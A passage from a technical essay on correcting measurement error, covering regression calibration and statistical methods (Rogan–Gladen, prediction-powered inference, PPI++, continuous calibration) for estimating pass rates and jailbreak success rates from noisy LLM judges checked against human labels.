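In the second row, the true values are exponential instead of Gaussian, and the result hardly changes. The correction is only approximate in the logistic column, so the data there were less noisy to isolate the effect of the mismatch. A heavily curved model with large errors could still be sensitive to distribution shape.

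Even a poorly matched validation population usually gives a more accurate slope than no correction. For classical error, the formulas from Li and colleagues imply that correction moves the slope further from the truth only if the true values in the validation population have less than half the variance of those in the main study. If they have more variance than those in the main study, the correction is incomplete but never makes the slope less accurate. Analysts can't observe the variance of the true values in the main study, so Li and colleagues suggest comparing the variance of the noisy measurements in the two populations, again after adjusting for the other inputs.

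The real-data example concerns exercise and cardiovascular disease in 18,510 male health professionals, 550 of whom developed the disease. A questionnaire measured moderate physical activity. Two validation groups, 484 men from the same cohort and 187 members of a separate health plan, also kept activity diaries.

| Calibration | Variance of questionnaire answers | Estimated effect | 95% interval |
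|---|---|---|---|
| None (main study) | 4.56 | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.03 |
| Same cohort | 4.26 | −0.19 | −0.31 to −0.07 |
| Separate health plan | 3.35 | −0.10 | −0.17 to −0.04 |

Li and colleagues treat the estimate from the same cohort as close to the truth and conclude that the mismatched calibration was biased but still better than none. However, their theory does not explain the difference between the two calibrations. The health-plan members varied less, which should have made their correction too large, but it was much smaller than the cohort's. The estimates imply calibration slopes of about 0.31 in the cohort and 0.57 in the health plan. Either the questionnaire tracked the diaries more closely among the health-plan members, which would violate the assumption that the instrument errs in the same way everywhere, or 187 men were too few to estimate the slope well. Detecting the first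 problem would require validated cases from the main population, because comparing variances would not reveal it.

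## Judge-graded pass rates checked against human labels

AI evaluators usually want to know what share of a model's answers are correct or unsafe, which is simpler than a regression slope. A judge labels thousands of answers, people label a few hundred, and the analyst combines the two. Since late 2025, several papers have developed and tested ways to do this, none of which assumes that the judge's errors are Gaussian. The methods use the human labels to estimate different things, so they also differ in what must be the same for the human-labelled answers and the rest.

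### Combining the two sets of labels

Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. The judge then accepts 60% of all answers. People label a random sample of 200, which happens to split exactly as expected:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 10 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the rows of this table, which give a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The estimated pass rate is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50.

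Prediction-powered inference needs only the totals. Write p for the judge's acceptance rate on the large set, and p_h and θ_h for the judge's and the people's rates in the human-labelled sample. The estimate is

θ = p − (p_h − θ_h)

Here the analyst subtracts 10 points, because the judge accepts 60% of the sample and people accept 50%.

A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human labels instead:

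θ = θ_h + λ(p − p_h)

If the judge accepts a larger share of answers in the large set than in the sample, the sample probably contained too many bad answers by chance, and the pass rate from human labels should be adjusted upward. The weight λ sets the size of the adjustment. At λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and at λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels. When the large set is much larger than the sample, the best λ is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of rejected answers that are correct, which here is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625.

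Another estimator uses the columns, counting each accepted answer as 0.75 of a correct answer and each rejected one as 0.125, which gives 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.50. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives it from the efficient influence function, which identifies the smallest variance an estimator can reach in large samples. The general formula also adds the average leftover error among the human-labelled answers, which is zero for yes/no labels but matters for continuous scores. The paper proves that, for yes/no labels, this estimator, tuned PPI++ and maximum likelihood all reach the minimum variance. Ordinary prediction-powered inference has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen's is larger still.

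All the methods give 50% here, but they differ in precision and in how an unrepresentative human-labelled sample affects them. The table assumes unlimited judge labels. In the last column, only 25% of the 200 human-labelled answers are correct, but the judge's error rates are unchanged.

| Method | Standard error, 200 random labels | Estimate if the sample is 25% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.5 points | 25% |
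| Rogan–Gladen | 4.6 points | 50% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.1 points | 40% |
| PPI++ or efficient influence function | 2.8 points | 32% |

The most precise methods are also the most sensitive to an unrepresentative sample, apart from using the human labels alone.

The judge's correlation with human labels limits how much even the best method can gain from the judge. With unlimited judge labels, the variance formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces to θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²)/m, where m is the number of human labels and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In the example, ρ² is 0.375, so using the judge reduces variance by at most as much as collecting 60% more human labels would, however many answers it grades.

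### Interval coverage in simulations and on Chatbot Arena

An interval for the Rogan–Gladen estimate has to reflect uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well as in the observed pass rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses an interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. The analyst adds one imaginary right judgment and one imaginary wrong one to the counts behind sensitivity, does the same for specificity, and adds about two passes and two fails to the counts behind the observed rate. These additions prevent a judge that made no mistakes on 20 answers from being treated as perfect. The analyst then calculates the interval's width from the variance formula, shifts its centre slightly as a correction, and cuts off anything outside 0% to 100%.

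The same paper tests the interval using the judge from the example above, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-labelled ones, half of them correct. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except when it was near 75%, where this judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out.

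The real data come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' responses. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six older models, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B. The researchers used 10% of the votes for calibration and the rest for testing, over 100 random splits. The correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of splits. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, so they could separate only models whose win rates were far apart.

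For grades with more than two categories, the analyst corrects the counts by inverting the misclassification matrix. In a small simulation with six review scores, the judge overused the middle of the scale and put 312 of 1,000 items in "weak accept", when only 250 belonged there. The corrected count was 265, but its standard error was five times that of the raw count.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* compares the methods in harder conditions. Its simulations use 2,000 answers, of which 20, 100 or 200 have human labels, and judges with sensitivity and specificity between 0.6 and 0.8. All the corrected 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time or more. With only 20 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was noticeably biased. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6 (J = 0.2), its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the efficient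 methods.

The paper's real data are 414 to 494 Arena votes for each of three match-ups between Claude Opus 4 and another model. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The paper again used 10% of the votes for calibration, over 1,000 random splits.

| Method | Width of 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | from 0% to almost 100% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |
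| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 | slightly above 90% |
| PPI++, efficient influence function, maximum likelihood | 0.27–0.30 | close to 90% |

Rogan–Gladen's 100% coverage is unimpressive because its intervals span most of the range from 0 to 1, and intervals that wide nearly always contain the true value. The result in the last row is also less impressive than it looks, because with 41 to 49 human votes and a win rate near 50%, the textbook 90% interval from the human votes alone is 0.23 to 0.26 wide. At the estimated accuracies, the better judges could narrow that interval by about a tenth and the worse ones by hardly anything, so an analyst using this dataset would have lost little by ignoring the judge.

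*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* examines when Rogan–Gladen is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If judge labels are unlimited and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for this to happen. Even then, Rogan–Gladen is more precise only for true rates from 17% to 83% with a judge that is 90% accurate, and from 6% to 94% with one that is 95% accurate. None of the seven judges assessed with Arena data qualified, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did qualify on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

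Both papers treat Arena votes as the truth. Users often disagree about which of two responses is better, so a low J there reflects this disagreement as well as the judge's mistakes.

### Continuous scores

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no. Marking both a 51 and a 99 as "correct" discards the difference between them. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, keep the score and calibrate it.

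1. Obtain trusted labels for a small share of the answers.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the trusted label from the judge's score. The curve may have any shape as long as it never falls as the score rises (isotonic regression).
3. Replace every answer's score with the curve's prediction, and average.
4. Add the average prediction error on the labelled answers, using for each answer a curve fitted without it.
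5. Bootstrap the whole procedure, refitting the curve each time.

The researchers recommend adding response length to step 2, because judges often favour long answers regardless of quality.

Steps 2 and 3 use the central idea of regression calibration, but here the noisy value replaces the outcome instead of an input, and the analyst wants the outcome's average instead of a slope. The judge's score doesn't have to be on the same scale as the truth. Step 4 has no counterpart in ordinary regression calibration. If the labelled answers are a random sample, it removes the bias from a badly shaped curve, so the poor shape only makes the estimate less precise.

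The main benchmark has 4,961 Arena prompts, each answered by five systems built on Llama models. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, not people, provided the trusted labels, so the results show how well a cheap model can reproduce an expensive model's scores. Calibration reduced the typical error from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures exclude one deliberately unhelpful system, for which the calibration failed.

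Uncorrected 95% intervals never contained the true value in 50 runs. Calibrating the scores but treating the fitted curve as exact would have given coverage of only 15% to 52%, while the bootstrap raised it to about 95%. Ranking the systems was much easier than measuring them. Raw scores put 91% of pairs in the right order, and scores calibrated using response length put 94% in the right order.

A separate test used human votes on 9,999 Arena pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and an average J of 0.41. Continuous calibration had a typical error of 0.004 and intervals of ±0.015, compared with 0.061 and ±0.136 for Rogan–Gladen with the best of five score cut-offs. Coverage was at least 95% for both methods.

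A ninefold difference in width is more than theory predicts. At a J of 0.41 and a true rate near 50%, the standard error of Rogan–Gladen is about 2.2 times that of the human labels alone. A score whose best cut-off has a J of about 0.41 can reduce the human-only standard error by roughly a quarter at most, so the ratio between the two methods should be about three. In a further comparison with matched samples, Landesberg and Narayan report typical errors of 0.009 and 0.032, a more plausible ratio of 3.6. The J of 0.41 is an average over three test conditions, and a much lower J in one of them could have inflated the error of Rogan–Gladen in the first comparison.

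### When the calibration data have a different failure rate

The advantage of continuous calibration depends on the calibration and test sets having similar rates of positive labels. Landesberg and Narayan kept the test set at its natural rate of 51% and varied the rate in the calibration set. The calibrated estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration labels were positive and 14 points too high when 70% were. Rogan–Gladen's absolute bias averaged less than 0.7 points. Simulations in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* show the same contrast.

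The cause is that the meaning of a judge's label depends on how common correct answers are. If a model is nearly always right, an accepted answer is almost certainly correct. If it is nearly always wrong, many accepted answers are mistakes by the judge. Sensitivity and specificity describe the judge separately on correct and wrong answers, so a change in their mix doesn't affect them. For yes/no labels, the bias of each method is a fixed share of the mismatch, meaning the calibration set's true rate minus the test set's:

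| Method | Bias as a share of the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1 |
| PPI++ or efficient influence function | 1 − ρ² |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 − J |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0 |

Continuous calibration follows the pattern in the second row. In Landesberg and Narayan's test, a mismatch of 21 points caused a bias of 14 points, two thirds of the mismatch, which implies a ρ² of about one third.

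Regression calibration has a related weakness. Li and colleagues showed that estimating a slope requires the true values to have the same variance in the calibration and main samples, though their means can differ. Estimating an average requires the means to match as well.

An analyst who draws the human-labelled answers at random from the test set should use one of the efficient methods. Rogan–Gladen is safer when the share of good answers in the calibration set may differ from the share in the test set, as when someone reuses last year's calibration set or deliberately collects equal numbers of good and bad answers. It assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, which may not hold when the same calibration is used for several models.

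### A real case: do AI reviewers repeat each other?

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had to correct a judge under these conditions in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They collected the criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals to measure how often two reviewers make the same criticism. This required comparing 65,704 pairs, so they had GPT-5.4 label each pair as similar or not.

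They calibrated the judge on 164 pairs, 70 similar and 94 not. It recognised 61 of the similar pairs (Se = 0.871) and 91 of the others (Sp = 0.968). The Rogan–Gladen correction is then

true rate = (observed rate − 0.032) / 0.840

Kim and colleagues correct an observed rate of 5% to about 2%. The judge's false alarms alone would produce an observed rate of 3.2%, so they set the estimate to zero when the observed rate is lower than that. They compute intervals by resampling both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times.

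| Criticisms from | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0–7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3–9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2–25.4% |

The correction lowers the first row by almost half. It hardly changes the last row, because this judge's false alarms and misses cancel out when the true rate is about 20%. Kim and colleagues report that AI reviewers overlap about six times as much as human reviewers, but the ratio is only 3.5 in the uncorrected labels.

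Much of that difference depends on three false alarms among 94 pairs. The corrected rate for two humans would be 5.7% with one false alarm, 0.8% with five, and zero with six. This sensitivity is why the interval in the first row is so wide. AI reviewers clearly overlap more than human ones, but these data can't distinguish a ratio of 4 from a ratio of 40.

The other estimators would have failed here because 43% of the calibration pairs are similar, compared with a few percent of the real pairs. With the same counts, prediction-powered inference would estimate the overlap between two humans at 9.7%, and the efficient estimator at 14%. Both are higher than the raw 6.0%, which is already inflated by the judge's mistakes.

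The Rogan–Gladen correction is still accurate only if the specificity is right. In 27 of the 94 dissimilar calibration pairs, the two criticisms concern the same part of the paper, which makes them hard to tell apart. By the study's estimates, only about 9% of dissimilar pairs from two human reviewers are hard in this way. If hard pairs cause most of the false alarms, the real false-alarm rate for human pairs is below 3.2% and the correction removes too much. The calibration set also contains no pairs of two human criticisms, so the correction assumes that the judge's error rates carry over to such pairs. Kim and colleagues describe this assumption as plausible but untested.

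### Rare failures

Safety evaluations often concern failures that happen in 2% of answers or fewer. At a 2% rate, a random sample of 200 human-labelled answers contains about four failures, usually between one and eight. If the judge catches all four, a 95% interval for its sensitivity still runs from 40% to 100%.

At such low failure rates, the correction depends mostly on specificity. With a specificity of 0.97, the other 196 answers contain about six false alarms, which gives the estimated specificity a standard error of 1.2 points. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by J, here 0.87, so the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, while the true rate is only 2%. A worse judge increases this error in proportion to 1/J, so halving J doubles it even if nothing else changes.

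The next table shows how many random human labels each method needs to reduce the standard error to half a percentage point. It assumes a true rate of 2%, a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.97 and unlimited judge labels.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| PPI++ or efficient influence function | 530 |
| Human labels alone | 780 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,230 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1,600 |

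Collecting extra failures for the calibration set seems a natural remedy, but with Rogan–Gladen it makes matters worse. With 100 failures and 100 good answers, the standard error rises from 1.4 to 1.9 points, because fewer labels are left for measuring specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing the labels after a pilot of about ten of each kind:

good answers ÷ failures ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − Sp)/(1 − Se))

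In this example the rule asks for about eleven good answers for every failure.

Intervals are also less reliable when the true rate is near zero. Analysts usually replace negative estimates with zero, which makes the average estimate slightly too high. This bias matters when averaging over many rare categories of failure. The simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* start at a true rate of 10%, and the Arena win rates are mostly far from zero, so good coverage in both is weak evidence that intervals are reliable at a failure rate of 2%.

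Shen and colleagues designed their method for cases with few human labels. It is a form of maximum likelihood, which looks for the failure rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable. The quantity to maximise is

n₁₁ log(θ·Se) + n₁₀ log(θ(1 − Se)) + n₀₁ log((1 − θ)(1 − Sp)) + n₀₀ log((1 − θ)Sp) + N₁ log p + N₀ log(1 − p)

The n's count human-labelled answers, and their subscripts give the human label first and the judge's second. N₁ and N₀ count the answers without human labels that the judge labelled as failures and non-failures, respectively, and p is the judge's expected failure rate, Jθ + 1 − Sp. With few human labels, the fit can produce implausible values of Se and Sp. Shen and colleagues therefore restrict each to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels, which narrows as more labels are added.

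The limits make the estimate less variable but can bias it. Shen and colleagues analyse the simpler case in which the analyst fixes sensitivity and specificity at slightly wrong values. The resulting bias doesn't shrink with more data, so unconstrained maximum likelihood does better once there is enough data. If θ is the share of answers that are failures, a mistake in the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal mistake in sensitivity. When 2% of answers are failures, it causes 49 times as much.

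The method was tested on two datasets with human labels. The test on SafeRLHF estimated how often the model Alpaca-7B gives unsafe responses, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The other test estimated the error rate of a small classifier on a set of toxic online comments. In both tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ or the efficient estimator, the same reduction as from adding about 10% more human labels.

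Splitting the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by up to 23% on the comments and by more than 30% on SafeRLHF. Like continuous calibration, this uses information that a yes/no label discards. The main results are mean squared errors, not interval coverage, and the theory does not cover limits calculated from the same labels used for fitting.

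In the split version, Shen and colleagues also assigned more human labels to the groups where the judge was less certain. When failures are rare, choosing which answers to label can matter more than choosing the estimator. In the 2% example, the judge flags 4.7% of answers. Of these, 38% are real failures, compared with 0.2% of the unflagged answers. A random sample of 200 contains only about nine flagged answers. If people instead label 69 flagged and 131 unflagged answers, and the analyst weights each group by its share of all answers, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 for the best method with random labels. But the 131 unflagged answers will usually contain no failures, and a single failure among them would raise the estimate by 0.7 points.

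## Whether a judge's error rates hold from one model to the next

An evaluator who compares several models usually grades them all with the same judge. Measuring that judge's sensitivity and specificity once and reusing the figures requires fewer human labels than measuring them for every model. Reuse is valid only if the judge is equally accurate on every model's answers. Otherwise its error is differential, and the correction can create a false difference between models that fail equally often.

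Suppose two models each fail 2% of the time. The judge catches 90% of each model's failures, but its specificity is 0.97 on the first model and 0.94 on the second. It therefore flags 4.7% of the first model's answers and 7.7% of the second's. The evaluator has human labels only for the first model, so they apply the Rogan–Gladen correction with Se = 0.90 and Sp = 0.97 to both. The estimates are 2.0% and 5.4%, so the second model appears to fail almost three times as often as the first.

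The correction widens the false gap from 2.9 points in the raw labels to 3.4, because it divides the gap by J, which is 0.87. With 10,000 answers per model, the raw gap is more than eight standard errors from zero, so it would look conclusive.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler derives the general formula. If an analyst corrects model A with figures measured on model B, the error in A's estimated rate in a large sample is

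[ θ(Se_A − Se_B) − (1 − θ)(Sp_A − Sp_B) ] / J_B

where θ is A's true rate. When θ is small, nearly all the error comes from specificity, as it does when correcting a single model's rate.

### Why the error rates differ

A judge whose error rate on each kind of answer stays the same can still have different overall error rates on different models, because models give different mixes of answers. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 9,415 risky Chinese queries. About 60% of Qwen3.5's safe answers contained refusal wording, compared with 15% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe answers with refusal wording and 7% of other safe answers, its specificity would be 0.97 on Qwen3.5 and 0.94 on DeepSeek-V3.2, as in the example above.

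Safe answers that are not refusals are probably harder to grade because many of them discuss the dangerous topic. Partial compliance is harder still, since the judge and the human labellers may disagree about how much help counts as unsafe, and any such disagreement will come up more often with a model that gives many borderline answers. Some answers also open with an apology and then help, or open helpfully and then provide nothing of use. A judge that gives too much weight to the opening will make more mistakes on models that write this way.

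*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) collects earlier reports of judge errors that differ from one model to the next. One team found that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake on other models. Another found that measured attack success fell as the models' answers grew longer, which may reflect the judge's errors rather than the models' safety. A third found that models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. A judge that favours its own model family will accept more of that family's answers, both good and bad.

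### Sharing one calibration between two models

Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key, so the models' true accuracy is known. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, graded answers from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler used a third of the questions in each subject for calibration and the rest for testing. For shared calibration, he measured each judge's error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models. For separate calibration, he split the same number of labels between the models and used PPI++, the tuned form of prediction-powered inference.

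The gaps below are Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | True gap | Raw labels | Shared calibration | Separate calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |
| Biology, Mistral | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
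| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Law, Mistral | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Law, Gemma 4 | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 | +1.0 |
| Engineering, Mistral | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |
| Engineering, Gemma 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 | +5.5 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but shared calibration placed it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. In maths, the models were practically tied, but shared calibration wrongly showed a clear lead for Qwen. Across the eight rows, the 95% intervals from shared calibration missed the true gap six times, compared with once for separate calibration, which used the same number of labels.

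The raw labels already had the models in the wrong order in biology, so shared calibration did not cause that error. When both models get the same Se and Sp, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. As long as J is positive, this correction enlarges the raw gap, right or wrong, but cannot change which model is ahead. The raw intervals missed the true gap in the same six rows. In the same paper's simulations, shared calibration had a larger bias and worse coverage than no correction when J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other.

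The cause in biology was mostly sensitivity, as both judges accepted about 75% of Gemma 3's right answers and more than 97% of Qwen's. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, whereas the answer key covers only the final letter. If a judge rejects an answer for thin reasoning but the letter is right, the rejection therefore counts as the judge's mistake. Both judges rejected the same share of Gemma 3's right answers, so the cause is probably how Gemma 3 wrote them. Error rates may differ less between models when judges see complete answers.

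The experiment shows no sign that the Gemma judge favours its own model family. Compared with Mistral, the Gemma judge was about 1 point more lenient towards Gemma 3 in maths and biology, and 6 to 8 points stricter in law and engineering.

As diagnostics, Fiedler recommends J for each model and the difference in J between models (ΔJ), both with confidence intervals. If the interval for ΔJ excludes zero, the analyst should not share calibration between models. Sharing may still be unsafe if the interval includes zero. In the maths results, the interval included zero with both judges, yet the formula above accounts for 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which shared calibration underestimated Gemma 3 with the Mistral judge.

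ΔJ can also fail to show a change in a judge's error rates, because a rise in sensitivity can offset a fall in specificity. With the Mistral judge in engineering, specificity was 0.16 lower on Gemma 3 than on Qwen. The interval for that difference clearly excluded zero, but the interval for ΔJ did not. An analyst should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which is possible with the paper's data, although its ΔJ rule does not require it.

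The paper gives no minimum J. When J is low, it advises weakening the claim rather than looking for an estimator that gives a more favourable answer. The biology results show why. With the Mistral judge, Rogan–Gladen with separate calibration gave an interval for the gap from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ is more stable because it gives the judge less weight as J falls, but its biology estimates were still about 9 or 10 points too high, probably because the calibration questions happened to favour Gemma 3. Fiedler used a single random split for each subject, so the results can't show how often this would happen.

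### Harmfulness judges measured against human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that style alone changes a judge's error rates. A language model rewrote each of 100 answers, half of them harmful, in three neutral styles. People who labelled the new versions agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time. The table compares the original answers with the style that affected the judges most.

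| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Missed, restyled | Safe answers flagged, original | Flagged, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so the smaller changes may be noise. The change in the HarmBench classifier's error rates is large enough to make a comparison misleading. If two models both gave harmful answers 20% of the time and differed only in style, this judge would flag 35% of one model's answers and 24% of the other's. Correcting both with the error rates for the original style would give estimates of 20% and 3%.

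Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, measured a judge's errors separately by model. Their organisation, FAR.AI, ranks models by how well they resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards. The judge combines three scores from GPT-5.4-mini and counts an attack as successful only if all three are high enough. People labelled 600 of the attacks.

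| Model | Failed attacks counted as successes | Successful attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 100 | no successes in the sample |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 100 | no successes in the sample |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 87 (4.6%) | 21 of 85 (24.7%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 2 of 67 (3.0%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |

The error rates varied more by type of harm than by model. The judge missed 33% of successful attacks in biology and 11% in cybersecurity. It wrongly counted 7.6% of failed attacks in chemistry as successes and less than 3% in every other domain.

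Timm and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors do not affect comparisons between models. The similar miss rates for Gemini and Grok are weak evidence for this, because the difference between them has a margin of error of about 11 points. The sample for these two models also contained roughly equal numbers of attacks that the judge counted as successes and as failures. Miss rates from such a sample do not apply to all attacks, because the sample over-represents attacks counted as successes if these are less common than failures in practice.

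The counts support the ranking better. People found real successes in 36% of the attacks on Grok that the judge had marked as failures and 20% of those on Gemini, so missed successes do not explain why Grok looked weaker. People found no successes in a random sample of 100 attacks on each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which is direct evidence of robustness whatever the judge's sensitivity. However, only Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both the validation sample and the leaderboard, which ranks newer versions of the other three models.

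The human labels were uncertain too. In a second round, reviewers rechecked the 84 cases where the judge and the human label disagreed, without seeing either verdict, and changed 18 labels. The judge had missed all five attacks on GPT-5.5 that were labeled successful in the first round, but reviewers reclassified all five as failed attacks. Since nobody rechecked the cases where the two agreed, this review could only lower the measured error rates.

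*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse judges. Its 6,642 human labels cover answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four published judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy depended on the combination of model and attack. On plain harmful requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% on answers from Gemma 27B.

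These figures do not describe judges in ordinary use, because people rated only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. They rated 5,205 of the 6,642 answers harmless, though the paper attaches its percentages to the wrong groups. The harmless answers in the test are therefore all ones that a judge had wrongly flagged, and the obvious refusals are missing. The study gives good evidence that accuracy on hard cases varies with the model, but little evidence about overall error rates.

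Requests can also affect a judge's errors. Yang and colleagues compared seven judges across 21 ways of rewording harmful queries, and each judge caught a smaller share of unsafe answers under two of the rewordings. If one model fails mainly on those queries, all seven judges will understate its failures. Most of the reference labels in this study came from other language models, with experts checking samples. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that one judge disagreed with the others on queries about one type of misuse, though all the judges agreed that few of the queries about violence were safe. Such disagreement shows that at least one judge is wrong but does not identify which.

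Error rates don't always vary this much. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used a Claude model to judge models from other companies, which avoids self-preference. The judge's agreement with people on unsafe answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in text that mixes languages. The paper describes this agreement as stable, but kappa does not show whether the remaining mistakes are false alarms or misses, and a comparison between models depends on that.

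### When attack success rates are comparable

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Researchers use these rates to claim that one model is safer than another, or that one attack is stronger. Chouldechova and colleagues say such claims require the rates to measure comparable quantities and to measure them accurately.

Published comparisons sometimes fail the first condition. In one paper, a new attack had a success rate of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new attack got 392 attempts at each request and the older one got a single attempt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts, so the two figures don't show which attack is better.

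The second condition fails when the judge's errors differ between models, even if its accuracy is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J is 0.6 on both, so ΔJ is zero and would not reveal the difference. Correcting both rates with the first system's sensitivity and specificity would give 50% and 73%.

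*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) states a principle that epidemiologists have known since the 1950s. The bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the judge's average signed errors in the two groups, not on its overall accuracy. A mediocre judge with the same average signed error in both groups can therefore bias a comparison less than a good judge that favours one of them.

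Repeated attempts make a judge's false alarms more damaging. If a judge has a specificity of 0.97 and its mistakes are independent, it has a 78% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 50 attempts against a model that never gives a harmful answer. Its specificity on the question "did any attempt succeed?" is then 0.22. The judge's error rates on that question therefore differ between attacks that use different numbers of attempts, even on the same model.

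In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that sampled the most answers had the highest reported success rate of those compared. It came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its judge-flagged answers that people had rated harmful. This correction adjusts for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed.

### Separate calibration, strata and bounds

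The simplest remedy is to collect human labels for every model and calibrate each one separately. The number of labels needed rises in proportion to the number of models. At the earlier figure of 530 random labels for a model that fails 2% of the time, ten such models would need 5,300.

Testing whether models can share a calibration takes no fewer labels than calibrating each model separately. An evaluator needs about 750 labelled good answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between specificities of 0.97 and 0.94. Fiedler similarly argues that some of the savings from sharing are unattainable because the evaluator needs labels from each model to justify it. The evaluator can then use those labels to calibrate each model separately. Sharing reduces the number of labels needed only if the test result also applies to later models, which is the assumption in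 question.

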